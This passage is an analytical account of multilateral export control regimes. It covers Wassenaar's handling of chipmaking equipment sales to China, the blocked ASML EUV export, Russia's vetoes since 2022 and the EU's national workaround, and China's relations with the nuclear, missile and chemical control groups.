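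Wassenaar members did have to report approved sales of one type of chipmaking machine, which deposits thin layers of material from gases and which manufacturers can use to make chips for missiles and satellites. In May 1998 the United States refused to let the American company Emcore sell one to the Hebei Semiconductor Research Institute, because it feared military use. Aixtron, a German company, sold the institute equivalent equipment. Emcore lost an order worth several million dollars, and the United States formally protested to Germany. GAO also found German machines of this type at institutes in Beijing and Nanjing that Washington considered too risky to supply.

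American policy was not especially strict either. Officials said they aimed to keep China two generations behind the best commercial technology, yet they approved most applications to sell chipmaking equipment to China. The Commerce Department had never checked how Chinese buyers used the machines. American, European and Japanese authorities all licensed equipment at least two generations more advanced than Wassenaar's control threshold.

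The United States also loosened its controls on computers before the other members agreed. In January 2002 it announced that American companies could sell China, India and Russia computers capable of up to 190,000 million theoretical operations per second without a licence. Wassenaar's limit was 28,000 million. Several members accused Washington of acting alone, and in September the group raised its own limit to the American level.

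The chip factories' benefit to China's armed forces is less clear. The F-22, then the newest American fighter, used a processor with 0.8-micron features, at least four generations behind what China could make, so Chinese factories could already produce chips fine enough for advanced weapons. But defence experts told GAO that China's arms industry had trouble turning components into reliable weapons.

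### The uses of a common list

Wassenaar's experts reviewed the control lists regularly, even when relations between members were poor. In December 2008, four months after Russia's war with Georgia, the members adopted 53 changes. In a leaked cable from Vienna, the US Department of State (2008) called Russia's role "unexpectedly cooperative".

From 1997 to 2000, half of the proposals that Wassenaar members adopted on chipmaking equipment and materials relaxed or removed controls, and a third added new ones. Some of the loosening was reasonable because civilian uses had spread. Gallium arsenide chips, for example, once had only military and aerospace uses but had become common in mobile phones.

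The list also gave some governments their legal power to control exports. Reinsch told the senators that some allies could control only goods on the common lists, because their laws did not allow a longer national list. Officials in these countries might therefore be unable to stop the sale of an unlisted item.

Some countries outside the group also used its lists. The United States encouraged former Soviet states to adopt the clubs' lists, helped them draft export laws and trained their customs officers. Reinsch said this was awkward because the main American export control law had expired, and foreign officials asked why they needed a law when the United States did not have one. Israel, which never joined Wassenaar, wrote the group's dual-use list into its own export rules, and Singapore based its list largely on the European Union's, which includes Wassenaar's items. An outsider that copies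 the list and enforces it is less likely to supply goods that members have refused to sell, and it gains no veto over later changes to the list.

At meetings, officials could learn how other governments judged risky buyers. In his written statement in *Wassenaar Arrangement and the Future of Multilateral Export Controls*, Holum says that members discussed Iran's arms purchases, North Korea's weapons production and the war in Sudan. In December 1996, they publicly confirmed that none of them was sending arms to Afghanistan. A former head of the secretariat told GAO that there had been "no spectacular results", but that things would be worse without the group.

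### One machine for SMIC

A 2018 sale to China shows both the effect and the limits of Wassenaar's control list. The seller, the Dutch company ASML, is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which use light to print a chip's pattern on a silicon wafer. Shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns, and EUV light has a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 for the previous generation. The list covered lithography machines that used wavelengths shorter than 193 nanometres, so ASML needed a Dutch licence to export an EUV machine.

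In 2014 China's government set a goal of building a world-leading chip industry by 2030, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. SMIC, a Chinese chipmaker whose first factories appeared in GAO's 2002 review, ordered an EUV machine in 2018, and the Dutch government approved the export. The United States could have vetoed it under COCOM, but under Wassenaar the decision belonged to the Netherlands alone.

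According to a January 2020 Reuters report, American officials first looked for a way to block the sale themselves. They could claim control over a foreign product bound for China if American parts made up more than 25 per cent of its value, but a Commerce Department audit found that the machine fell below that threshold. They then held at least four rounds of talks with Dutch officials. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo raised the sale with Prime Minister Mark Rutte in June 2019. When Rutte visited the White House on 18 July, American officials gave him an intelligence report on what China might gain from the technology.

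Soon afterwards the Dutch government let the licence expire. The machine, worth about $150 million, stayed in the Netherlands, and ASML still had no permission to ship it at the end of 2021.

Wassenaar contributed the list entry, so the Dutch government already had the power to stop the sale when Washington objected. Washington persuaded the Dutch government directly, and succeeded partly because ASML had no competitor. If a German or Japanese company had also made EUV machines, the United States would have had to persuade a second government, as it had failed to do when Aixtron replaced Emcore. Persuading the Dutch also took more than a year and the attention of very senior officials, which Washington could hardly have given to every machine on the list. The Netherlands did not restrict ASML's best older-generation machines until 2023.

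### Russia's part and the allies' part

Russia was a main obstacle to better reporting. It joined France in opposing wider arms reports and Ukraine in opposing stricter dual-use rules. Experts told GAO that it had also held up fuller denial notices and more openness about small arms. Russia also disagreed with the United States about Iran. Its Wassenaar representative said that Russia treated Iran as a "normal country" for export control.

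Disagreement about China came mainly from former COCOM members. Germany, Japan and the Netherlands approved the sales that worried the United States, and Russia had no say in their licences. Even complete and prompt reports would only have told the United States more about sales its allies were openly willing to make.

The strongest case for blaming Russia is its opposition, shared by Ukraine, to a rule against undercutting. A senior Wassenaar official told GAO that only such a rule could realistically relieve the competitive pressure to approve sales. Under the version the United States proposed in 1999, Germany could not have supplied the institute in Hebei after the American refusal. But the rule would also have given Washington much of the power it lost when COCOM ended, and Reinsch said the allies had insisted for seven years that they would never accept another export veto. They might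 well have rejected the rule even without Russian and Ukrainian opposition.

Russia's veto over the common list did not keep new chip technology off it either. In December 2019 all the members, including Russia, agreed to control software for designing the patterned masks that EUV machines use, and know-how for finishing wafers for 5-nanometre chips. In December 2021, two months before Russia invaded Ukraine, they also agreed to control design software for a new type of transistor intended for even more advanced chips.

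## Russia's vetoes since 2022 and the ways around them

Russia and Ukraine both stayed in Wassenaar after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The United States, the European Union and other supporters of Ukraine restricted exports to Russia, choosing the goods partly from the clubs' common lists, as Brockmann describes in *The multilateral export control regimes*, a review of 2022 in SIPRI's yearbook. Any item that members added to Wassenaar's list was now likely to become harder for Russia to buy, and Russia could still veto additions.

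### What the members still agreed

Wassenaar's first plenary after the invasion of Ukraine met in Vienna on 30 November and 1 December 2022. Governments had submitted 105 proposals for that year's review of the lists. The members added entries for electric motors that drive submarines and for supersonic flight technology, and updated entries on fast computers, lasers, satellite-navigation jammers and inertial measurement equipment. Russia could have vetoed any of these changes but did not.

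In 2022 the members did not agree on controls for quantum technology or additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing. Brockmann expected both to need more time regardless of the war. He also points out that it is hard to write entries for new technologies without the entries soon going out of date. The failure to agree is therefore weak evidence of a Russian veto. The evidence is stronger for 2025, by which time all 27 EU governments had agreed on such controls.

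Wassenaar's public statements do not show how many proposals have failed since then. The *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2023 Outcomes* (2023) describes the control lists as "updated and improved", and the statements for the next two years repeat the sentence. In a memorandum to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025* (2025), however, the European Commission, the EU's executive, explains that the clubs made few changes in 2024 because of Russia's behaviour since the invasion.

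At the plenary of 3–4 December 2025, the members revised entries on seabed surveying equipment, parachutes, ceramic composites, lasers and cameras. They stopped controlling some underwater vision and lighting systems that no longer had military significance. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement, they also continued to exchange information about arms flows to conflict areas and about their licensing decisions. The next plenary was due in Vienna in December 2026, under a South Korean chair.

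### What Russia blocked

Wassenaar does not publish failed proposals or say who opposed them, so the clearest evidence comes from controls that governments later adopted on their own. In November 2025 the EU added a "500 series" of entries to its dual-use list for items that Wassenaar had not agreed to control, according to the law firm Pillsbury's guide *New EU and UK Export Controls on Emerging Technologies* (2025). They were the first entries on the EU list that the clubs' members had not approved unanimously, as Ghebregergis, Lorello and Agius (2026) explain in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026*.

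| Technology | Result in Wassenaar | EU control without Wassenaar |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum computers and related technology | Discussed in 2022, not agreed | November 2025 |
| Additive manufacturing machines | Discussed in 2022, not agreed | November 2025 |
| Chipmaking and chip-testing equipment | Several additions not agreed | November 2025, extended in November 2026 |
| Advanced computing chips | Additions not agreed | November 2025, extended in November 2026 |
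| Fast computers | Existing entry updated in 2022 | Not needed |
| Submarine motors | New entry agreed in 2022 | Not needed |
| Lasers and cameras | Entries revised in 2025 | Not needed |

The Commission announced the later additions on 14 September 2026. They include equipment for making and inspecting the masks used in EUV lithography, machines that clean single wafers, and more types of advanced chip, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). *Check your material master* (2026), a guide for exporters from the software company AEB, also lists machines that deposit the metals molybdenum and ruthenium. The new list took effect on 20 November.

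It is less clear that Russia blocked controls on some other goods. WorldECR lists coatings and peptide synthesisers (machines that assemble short chains of amino acids) among the EU's 2025 additions, but that update also included changes the clubs had agreed.

The updated entry on fast computers does not make up for the missing entries on chips. It relies on adjusted peak performance, which *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/2003* (2025) defines as the adjusted rate at which a computer adds and multiplies numbers of 64 bits or more. AI chips mostly compute with much shorter numbers, so a chip can be very good at training AI models and still score poorly. To cover such chips, the members would need a new entry or a new measure, and Russia could veto either.

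SIPRI, the European Commission and several law firms attribute the deadlock to Russia, but none shows that Russia was the only member to object to each item. People often call the attempt to proceed despite the deadlock "Wassenaar minus one", which implies that the other 41 members agree. The EU countries, Britain and the United States have adopted similar controls, but that does not establish that India, South Africa or Türkiye would have accepted the same entries.

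### Countries waiting to join

Russia can also veto new members. Montenegro, which belongs to NATO and hopes to join the EU, began trying to join Wassenaar about ten years ago. A Montenegrin government document says Russia has been "obstructing the process of accepting new members for some time". The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025), a reprint of a Radio Free Europe report, quotes the document and adds that the Russian embassy did not respond to questions. A week later the plenary reviewed the pending applications but admitted nobody.

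The European Commission reported only that one participating country had blocked Albania's application. Serbia is also waiting, according to military analyst Aleksandar Radić. Serbia has much better relations with Moscow than Montenegro does, so Russian hostility to NATO members may not explain every delay.

Wassenaar had stopped growing before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. Its last new member was India in 2017, when Montenegro had already been trying to join for about two years. The invasion cannot explain why Montenegro was not admitted in those first years, although its plans to join NATO had already strained its relations with Russia.

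Montenegro already follows Wassenaar's rules, so keeping it out does little harm to export controls. The delay matters more for its EU application, because joining Wassenaar is one of the tasks the EU has set it. Radić argues that the EU should make allowances, since admission to Wassenaar depends on Russia.

### Why Russia stays

A Russian veto does not preserve Russia's access to chips or quantum computers from the countries that have sanctioned it. According to a CSIS analysis reported in WorldECR's *US, allies explore Russia's exclusion from Wassenaar export control regime* (2024), Russia has other reasons to stay in the Wassenaar Arrangement (WA). It sees membership as a way to keep its international status, "ensure that the WA is not directed against it" and block proposals that could harm its economy or security.

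Russia has a point, since other members now base sanctions on the lists of a group that formally targets no country. For Moscow, agreeing to a new entry could mean helping to write the next round of sanctions.

The veto may also help Russia buy goods through other countries. WorldECR cites a European Parliament briefing finding that Western components still reach the Russian arms industry through intermediaries in China, Hong Kong, Türkiye, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere. After one overnight attack in October 2025, Ukraine's president said that the 549 weapons Russia had used contained nearly 103,000 foreign-made components. A new entry on Wassenaar's common list would commit Türkiye, as a member, to license exports of the item, while an entry on only the EU or American list would not. But many drone components are probably too ordinary for the blocked entries to cover, so this motive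 can explain only part of Russia's behaviour.

### Matching national lists

Governments can control an item without Wassenaar's agreement if their own laws allow it. After 2022 France, Germany, Italy, Spain, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden adopted national controls on new technologies, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. Britain introduced its own in 2024. The lists covered similar goods but differed in wording, legal form and scope.

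These differences left a gap within the EU, because most dual-use goods can move between EU countries without a licence. If the Netherlands controlled a machine and a neighbouring country did not, a buyer could have it delivered to the neighbour and export it from there. Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national dual-use control lists* (2026) explains that EU law lets a government require a licence for an item on another member's national list. Governments do not have to use this power, so the gap remains in countries that choose not to.

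The United States gave other governments an incentive to match its controls. In September 2024 the Commerce Department introduced controls on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking equipment and some other items, along with a licence exception called Implemented Export Controls. An American company could ship an item without a licence to a country that had adopted an equivalent control, but needed a licence to ship it to most other countries.

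A government that wanted easier access to American equipment therefore had a reason to adopt the same control. Once it did, anyone sending the item on to a third country would normally need that government's permission as well. None of this required a Wassenaar vote, but the United States alone decided which foreign controls were equivalent.

The EU treats its closest partners similarly. According to Pillsbury, a general authorisation lets European companies export most listed items, including the new 500 series, to the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland without individual licences.

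Matched national lists still lack the notification duties that come with a common list. If Germany refuses to export a quantum computer, it has no duty under the arrangement to send Türkiye or India a denial notice, because the item is not on the common list. Either country could then approve a similar sale without knowing about the refusal. Governments can share this information by other means, but each group of partners has to organise that itself.

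### The EU's update of September 2025

National controls were harder to turn into a common EU list. The EU's dual-use list binds exporters in all 27 countries, and the Commission can amend it without passing a new law, but only within limits. Article 17(1) of the EU's dual-use regulation lets it add items to reflect commitments that governments "have accepted as members of" the export control clubs. When Wassenaar's members agreed on no new controls, the Commission had no new Wassenaar commitments to add to the list. It could not make those commitments itself because the EU is not a member of Wassenaar.

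In a January 2024 white paper, the Commission identified Article 17(1) as a possible way around Russia's vetoes, according to Mondaq's *EU updates dual-use export control list*. That May, EU ministers promised to work on adding to EU law controls that Russia had blocked. Valdis Dombrovskis, the Commission's trade chief, welcomed the promise, according to Export Compliance Daily's *EU Pursuing New Law to Adopt Wassenaar Controls Vetoed by Russia* (2024).

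A year later, on 23 May 2025, the governments told the European Commission that they had all agreed to control additional items. The Commission wrote that they had done so "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". This supplied the legal basis, because Article 17(1) refers to commitments that governments have accepted as members of a club. The Commission reasoned that the club did not have to put the items on its own list first.

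The Commission adopted the new list on 8 September, and the European Parliament had two months to object. The list took effect on 15 November, three years after Wassenaar's members had discussed quantum technology and additive manufacturing without agreement. Britain brought in similar entries on 16 December.

The Commission's interpretation stretches the regulation. Its earlier updates copied changes that all of a club's members had approved. Cyprus also accepted the new commitments, although it does not belong to Wassenaar. But the EU governments had agreed to the additions unanimously, so none of them was likely to object.

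In July 2026 the European Commission asked to keep its power to update the list for another five years. Its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) presents adding the blocked items as one of the normal uses of that power. The second update came days after the original term ended in September, so neither the Parliament nor the Council, which represents the governments, seems to have opposed the extension.

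The Commission has also asked for public comment on whether the whole regulation is still fit for purpose, according to MLex's *European Commission seeks feedback on dual-use export controls* (2026). Ghebregergis and colleagues think the review could give the EU a quicker way to adopt controls by itself.

The EU had another motive besides Russia's veto. The white paper also warned that governments without a common European position were exposed to outside pressure. The Netherlands had dealt with American demands over ASML largely alone, and in October 2023 the United States extended its own rules to older ASML machines without waiting for Dutch agreement. Even so, the common list has not replaced national ones. In July 2026 the Commission published a new compilation of controls that individual countries still maintained.

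### Expulsion or a new group

The CSIS analysis lists an "expulsion mechanism" among the causes of delay, although the founding text contains no such mechanism. In the trade journal WorldECR (2022), the American export control specialists Kevin Wolf and Emily Weinstein confirm that Russia would have to consent to its own removal, even after invading another member. In January 2024, American and EU officials discussed excluding Russia and whether the other members could continue without it.

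Wolf and Weinstein proposed a fifth club, made up of technologically advanced democracies. They saw an opportunity in the sanctions on Russia. In 2022 allied governments changed their laws to let them control goods outside the clubs' lists, and their officials began coordinating controls every day. Wolf and Weinstein feared that this cooperation would fade unless governments gave it a permanent structure.

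They suggested beginning with a document recording what the allies had already agreed to do about Russia. The governments could then write a charter and quickly adopt a first joint control, probably on unlisted goods for military users in countries under arms embargoes. Members would need laws that let them restrict exports to particular countries, including China, and would have to hire more technical experts. In return, they would face fewer licence requirements in trade with each other, and most American re-export controls would not apply to their companies.

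The new club would have a wider purpose than Wassenaar. It could respond to China's efforts to dominate important technologies, to the use of commercial technology for repression, and to weaknesses in supply chains. Wolf and Weinstein acknowledged that governments would find it much harder to agree about China than about an invasion. They also expected it to be hard to separate genuine security controls from protectionism.

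Their proposal would remove Russia's veto but not the disagreements about China between Washington and its allies. A club based on shared hostility to Russia could also weaken when one government changes its policy. SIPRI found that Western countries coordinated their arms embargoes on Russia less closely in 2025 because American policy had changed.

Christopher Ford, a former US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation, recommends adding to the existing clubs rather than replacing them. In *Rethinking Multilateral Controls for a Competitive World* (2022), he argues that the nuclear, chemical and biological clubs remain useful because even rival powers do not want more states to acquire such weapons. He is much more critical of Wassenaar and the missile club, where Russia can "weaponize" the consensus rule to keep the lists out of date. He suggests that like-minded members could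 form smaller "sub-regimes" alongside them, and that controls could depend more on the country of destination than on the type of item.

Ford explains why a veto matters more in a contest between major powers. Wassenaar's founders expected large states to trade fairly freely with each other while keeping dangerous goods from a few small ones such as North Korea. China's policy of combining civilian and military industry makes it harder to rely on a buyer's civilian status when approving a sale. Under these conditions, a club that cannot name a major power as a concern or add new technology to its list leaves out much of what its stricter members want to control.

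He also worried that members could not remove outdated controls, which might stop them from arming their allies. Wassenaar's recent record supports this concern less, at least for dual-use goods, since members agreed to drop several items in December 2025.

### The case for keeping Russia inside

Wolf and Weinstein wanted to keep the old clubs, even though Russia belonged to three of them and would remain in Wassenaar unless it chose to leave. If the other 41 members left Wassenaar to found a replacement, many would have to rewrite export laws based on its lists. The EU's solution would also be at risk, because it relies on commitments that governments make as Wassenaar members.

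Another argument for keeping Russia is that some non-members that copy Wassenaar's lists might stop if they came to see them as tools of an alliance against Russia or China. György Molnár, who heads Wassenaar's secretariat, told an Arms Trade Treaty conference in August 2026 that the group holds regular discussions with 45 non-member countries, and he called the lists a "public good" (Molnár 2026, *General Debate Statement*). A SIPRI backgrounder similarly warns that controls aimed at particular states could weaken the legitimacy of the clubs and of export controls generally.

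The legitimacy argument is stronger against a new club with named targets than against the EU's 500 series. The series applies to exports to every country outside the EU, and governments then decide which sales to allow. A non-member could copy the EU's entries as easily as Wassenaar's, without declaring anyone an adversary.

The value of Russian participation also depends on the goods being controlled. Russia is still a major arms exporter, so a common arms list without it would leave out an important supplier. But it supplies few of the world's advanced chips, chipmaking machines or quantum computers, so controls on those goods can be almost as effective without Russia if the countries that make them agree.

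## Russia and China in the nuclear, missile and chemical control groups

Russia can veto changes to the control lists of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime. China belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group but not to the Missile Technology Control Regime. Neither country belongs to the Australia Group, which covers chemical and biological goods. All four groups decide by consensus, so comparing them gives some idea of how much having a rival as a member changes a group's work.

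The Elcano Royal Institute's *Multilateral export controls* distinguishes clubs that tried to include the most important suppliers from those, such as the Australia Group, that put effective control first. It describes the missile club and Wassenaar as compromises because they admitted Russia. Neither superpower wanted more states to have nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union was one of the nuclear club's seven founders in 1975, even though COCOM was still restricting sales to it.

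### Lists and new members since 2022

All four clubs have kept updating their lists since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Most of the details below come from Brockmann's reviews for SIPRI.

| Club | Which of the two belongs | Last new member | List changes in 2022 and 2023 | Public statement after the plenary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | Russia and China | 2013 | Small clarifications, plus new entries on making heavy water | Not agreed in either year |
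| Missile Technology Control Regime | Russia | India, 2016 | Editorial changes and clarifications in 2022 | Not agreed in either year |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | Russia | India, 2017 | New entries on submarine motors, supersonic flight and some equipment for making electronic components | Issued by the chair |
| Australia Group | Neither | India, 2018 | Four marine toxins and a chemical ingredient added, cholera toxin removed | Issued by the chair |

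The slowdown is clearest in the missile club's control list. NTI's *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* records new controls on tungsten alloys in 2009, gel-propellant rocket motors in 2017 and a propellant chemical in 2018. In 2022 the members agreed only on minor wording changes, and their one change in April 2024 was to a technical note about iron alloys.

Russia held the missile club's rotating chair when it invaded Ukraine. Most members stopped working with the Russian chair, who still led official visits to Belarus, the United Arab Emirates, Vietnam, Mexico and Pakistan that year. The missile and nuclear clubs both then struggled to choose new chairs. Several countries volunteered, but Russia would accept very few of them, and for a time Brazil chaired both clubs. The nuclear club eventually chose South Africa as its next chair and reaffirmed its guidelines and lists in 2025,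 according to an Argentine document published by UNODA, the United Nations' disarmament office.

The consensus rule has frustrated the United States as well as Russia. Since 2017 the United States has proposed looser missile club rules for drones because American manufacturers were losing sales to foreign competitors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025). The other members did not agree, so in 2020 the Trump administration reinterpreted the existing rules to allow more drone sales.

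The Australia Group can discuss Russia more freely than the other clubs can. In June 2026 it named Russia among the countries whose chemical and biological activities worried its members (Australia Group 2026). It also urged all governments to control exports of chloropicrin, a choking agent that Russia has allegedly used in Ukraine. Wassenaar's members could hardly agree on a similar appeal about Russian weapons while Russia had a veto.

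The Australia Group has admitted no one since India in 2018, so keeping Russia and China out has not helped it grow. Growth in all four clubs had stopped before 2022. Russia's veto may be blocking particular applicants, but it cannot be the main reason for the general halt. Many of the countries that make the controlled goods had already joined, leaving fewer obvious candidates.

Some countries have promised to follow a club's rules without joining, which requires no vote. Cyprus did this with the Missile Technology Control Regime in 2023. Albania and Montenegro, both still waiting to join Wassenaar, did it with the Australia Group in 2025, the first countries to do so in ten years.

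The clubs control such different things that their lists are only a rough guide to Russia's influence. Methods for making heavy water, which some reactors use and which can help a country produce plutonium for bombs, change slowly, so the nuclear list may need only a few clarifications a year. Russia and China have their own nuclear weapons and sell reactors abroad, so tighter nuclear controls do them little harm and make it harder for new nuclear powers to emerge. Wassenaar's list covers chips and quantum computers, which change quickly and which Russia wants to buy. The nuclear club's record therefore shows that rivals can keep a list up to date when they share an interest in it, but it is weaker evidence that they can do so for goods that one of them needs.

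### China's promises in the 1990s

China belonged to none of the four clubs in September 1996, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction*. In the 1980s China had sold intermediate-range missiles to Saudi Arabia and nuclear technology to Pakistan. The United States complained only mildly at the time, partly because it valued China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union.

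American policy became stricter after 1989. In 1991 the United States sanctioned China for supplying Pakistan with parts for M-11 missiles. It waived the sanctions in 1992 after China promised to follow the missile club's guidelines. In 1993 the United States found that China had again supplied M-11 parts to Pakistan, and imposed sanctions again. It waived these in 1994 after China repeated its promise.

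In 1995 China reportedly sold Pakistan ring magnets used in centrifuges that enrich uranium. The Clinton administration decided not to impose sanctions. In 1996 China promised to supply only nuclear facilities that were open to international inspection. The Congressional Research Service concluded that China's missile sales had broken its promises and American law, but no treaty, because the guidelines of the Missile Technology Control Regime are not a treaty.

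*Engaging China In the International Export Control Process* (Pollack and Goldman, 1997), a brief for the research organisation RAND, set out options for American policy that would give China a larger part in controlling destabilising military and dual-use exports. It treated China as a supplier whose cooperation the United States needed, and not only as a buyer to be restricted. Much of what China did over the next seven years fits that aim. It wrote detailed export control regulations, joined the nuclear export control group and applied to join the missile group, although the United States continued to threaten sanctions throughout.

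### China in the nuclear club

The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted China on 28 May 2004. The Arms Control Association's *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* explains that the US government supported Chinese membership more firmly in the nuclear group than in the missile regime, partly because China was already an acknowledged nuclear power.

Under the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines, since 1992 members should not sell reactors or nuclear fuel to a country unless it accepts international inspection of all its nuclear sites. The guidelines exempt the five nuclear powers recognised by the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but not Pakistan, which keeps its weapons plants closed to inspectors. They also exempt agreements a member made before joining. A few weeks before it joined, China signed a contract to build Pakistan a second reactor at Chashma, in Punjab province.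 The other members accepted that this contract was exempt.

China later agreed to build a third and a fourth reactor at Chashma, and the plan became a public dispute in 2010. China argued that an earlier cooperation agreement with Pakistan covered these reactors. American officials replied that China had not mentioned the reactors when it described its existing commitments to Pakistan on joining the group, so it needed the other members' consent. In May of that year, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs wrote in *Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2010) that China applied "stringent export control measures" to nuclear goods.

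China built the reactors without asking for consent, and they started up in 2016 and 2017. It also supplied two much larger ones near Karachi, which started up in 2021 and 2022. Work on a fifth reactor at Chashma began in December 2024.

International inspectors monitor all these reactors, so Pakistan could not easily use them to make bombs. But the inspection rule is meant more broadly to deny civilian nuclear trade to countries that keep other plants closed to inspectors. China's sales removed much of the pressure on Pakistan to open them. Other members could protest but not stop the sales, because the Nuclear Suppliers Group, like Wassenaar, lets each government decide what it exports.

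Russia's 1995 promise on arms sales to Iran also exempted existing contracts, but it came with a list of the remaining deliveries. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's exemption referred to earlier agreements only in general terms, so China could include reactors it had not mentioned in 2004.

Russia stretched the rules before China did. In 2001 it supplied fuel for Indian reactors at Tarapur, citing safety, although nearly all the other members objected. In 2008 the United States persuaded the club to exempt India from the inspection rule, and China reluctantly let the exemption pass. Unlike Russia, the United States had obtained every member's consent, but the exemption made it harder to insist that China respect the same rule in Pakistan.

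India applied for full membership of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in 2016. China opposed the application, arguing that members should first agree on criteria for countries that had not signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Pakistan, a close partner of China that also has not signed the treaty, applied at about the same time. Some other members had doubts about India, but China was the most prominent opponent. India was still seeking support in 2023, with American backing. The group had 48 members in May 2026, the same number as before India applied (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026).

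Between 2016 and 2018 India joined the three clubs in which China had no vote. This suggests that China's membership helped keep India out of the nuclear club, though the treaty also matters more there than in the others. Members friendly to the West have also used their veto. Italy blocked India's application to the missile club in October 2015, during a dispute over two Italian marines whom India accused of killing fishermen. It dropped its objection the next year after the two countries reached a deal.

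### The missile club's refusal

China at first regarded the Missile Technology Control Regime as unfair because its Western members restricted sales of ballistic missiles, in which China had invested heavily, while still selling combat aircraft that could also deliver bombs. *Bridging the gap* (Huang, 2012), a study published by the British government, describes how China's position gradually changed under sanctions and international pressure.

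In November 2000 China promised not to help other states develop missiles that could carry a nuclear weapon. It defined these as missiles able to deliver 500 kilograms over 300 kilometres, the same threshold the Missile Technology Control Regime uses. In August 2002 it published missile export regulations and a control list. According to Huang, these followed the regime's guidelines closely and were stricter in some areas. They also let officials stop the export of an unlisted item if it might contribute to a missile programme.

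The club's Polish chair, Mariusz Handzlik, invited China to take part in 2002–03, and China's disarmament ambassador sent a formal letter in 2004. After two days of talks that June, a Chinese spokesman said the next chair, the Argentine diplomat Carlos Sersale di Cerisano, had promised to consider the application positively, according to Rediff. Several members, above all the United States, then blocked the application because they doubted that China was willing or able to enforce its new rules.

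An older reason for the club's caution was also that its founders had seen China as one of the countries they were trying to keep missile technology from. Membership would have given Chinese officials access to information other governments shared about missile buyers and their suppliers, some of them Chinese companies.

Every member must agree to admit a new one, so the club never had to reject China formally. NTI lists China's application as "under review", and SIPRI still described it as pending in June 2026, 22 years after China applied.

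China's conduct since then gives some support to both sides. It has kept its regulations and expanded its lists. But in 2010 American analysts questioned its commitment to the guidelines because of reports that it had sold missile technology to Pakistan, Iran and North Korea. In 2012 Huang wrote that Chinese arms companies still wanted to supply Pakistan and Iran. Kan (2015), in *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles*, names the same three countries as recipients of Chinese weapons technology. Most of these reports rest on American intelligence that outsiders cannot check. They also do not show whether the government approved the sales or failed to notice them.

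It is hard to know whether membership would have changed this. China kept supplying Pakistan after it joined the nuclear group, which gives reason to doubt it. But the refusal discouraged Chinese officials, who told Huang that the club had not returned their gesture of goodwill.

### Talks with Wassenaar and the Australia Group

China also held five rounds of talks with Wassenaar about its principles and practices, the last in 2008. Accounts differ on whether China applied to join. SIPRI writes that China applied to Wassenaar, the missile club and the Australia Group in the 2000s. But a diplomat in Vienna, where Wassenaar has its secretariat, told the *South China Morning Post* in 2026 that China had "never actually applied for membership".

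The diplomat's version seems more likely for Wassenaar. In 2012 Chinese officials told Huang privately that they saw little to gain from joining, since their controls on conventional arms already matched Wassenaar's. They were also reluctant to consider applying until the missile club admitted China. The Wassenaar Arrangement announced that its members reviewed "current membership applications" in December 2025, but did not name the applicants.

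The diplomat thought Russia, the United States, South Korea and Japan might disagree about a Chinese application. The group has kept in touch with Chinese officials and invited them to its regular briefings. China has held similar consultations with the Australia Group since 2006.

SIPRI suggests that the three clubs look again at Chinese membership. It argues that even small steps might encourage China to bring its national controls closer to the common lists, but admits that this would be very difficult now.

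### How China controls its own exports

China has copied much of Wassenaar's control lists without joining. Its 2002 arms export list has 14 categories and is almost identical to Wassenaar's munitions list, according to Huang. In 2012, its dual-use list covered only parts of Wassenaar's. China adopted a general Export Control Law in 2020 and detailed dual-use regulations in 2024, which made its lists more precise and closer to those of the four clubs, as SIPRI found in April 2026. The Chinese Ministry of Justice has acknowledged that some controlled items, including drones, come from Wassenaar's list.

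China's enforcement was much weaker than its written rules when Huang studied it. By 2012 the authorities had publicly punished only four or five violations. They usually investigated after receiving intelligence from the United States, Britain or the European Union, and they avoided investigating large state-owned companies. Some industries were also hard to supervise. In 2008, for example, China had 1,855 declared chemical facilities, about a third of the total for all members of the Chemical Weapons Convention.

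The Chinese government did sometimes stop an arms deal. In 2008 it cancelled a shipment to Zimbabwe after an international outcry, and in 2011 it punished two companies for discussing arms sales with Libya's government. RAND's *Chasing the Dragon*, a study of China's export control system, treats such administrative capacity as a test of whether China can carry out its international commitments.

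China now has much more of that capacity, at least for goods whose sale it wants to restrict. Since 2023 it has required export licences for a growing range of critical minerals, including rare earths, and in some cases this has amounted to a ban. European companies have complained of long waits and demands for detailed information, including photographs of their production lines. In December 2024 China prohibited exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and in January 2026 it banned sales of all dual-use goods to military users in Japan.

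China's measures served a different purpose from the clubs' controls. SIPRI regards them partly as retaliation for American chip controls and tariffs and for remarks about Taiwan by Japan's prime minister. China says they protect its national security. They cover many materials that the clubs do not consider dual-use. In April 2026 China placed seven European organisations on its control list over arms sales to Taiwan, one day after the EU had sanctioned Chinese companies for supplying Russia.

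The China Kennisnetwerk (2026), a Dutch research network, explains the change partly as a response to the United States, which China believed was exploiting other countries' dependence on American technology. China also adopted one of the American practices it had most criticised, applying re-export controls to some foreign goods made with Chinese components, such as a machine assembled in Germany from Chinese parts. In October 2025 it extended these controls to certain critical minerals, but soon suspended the extension for a year after an agreement with the United States.

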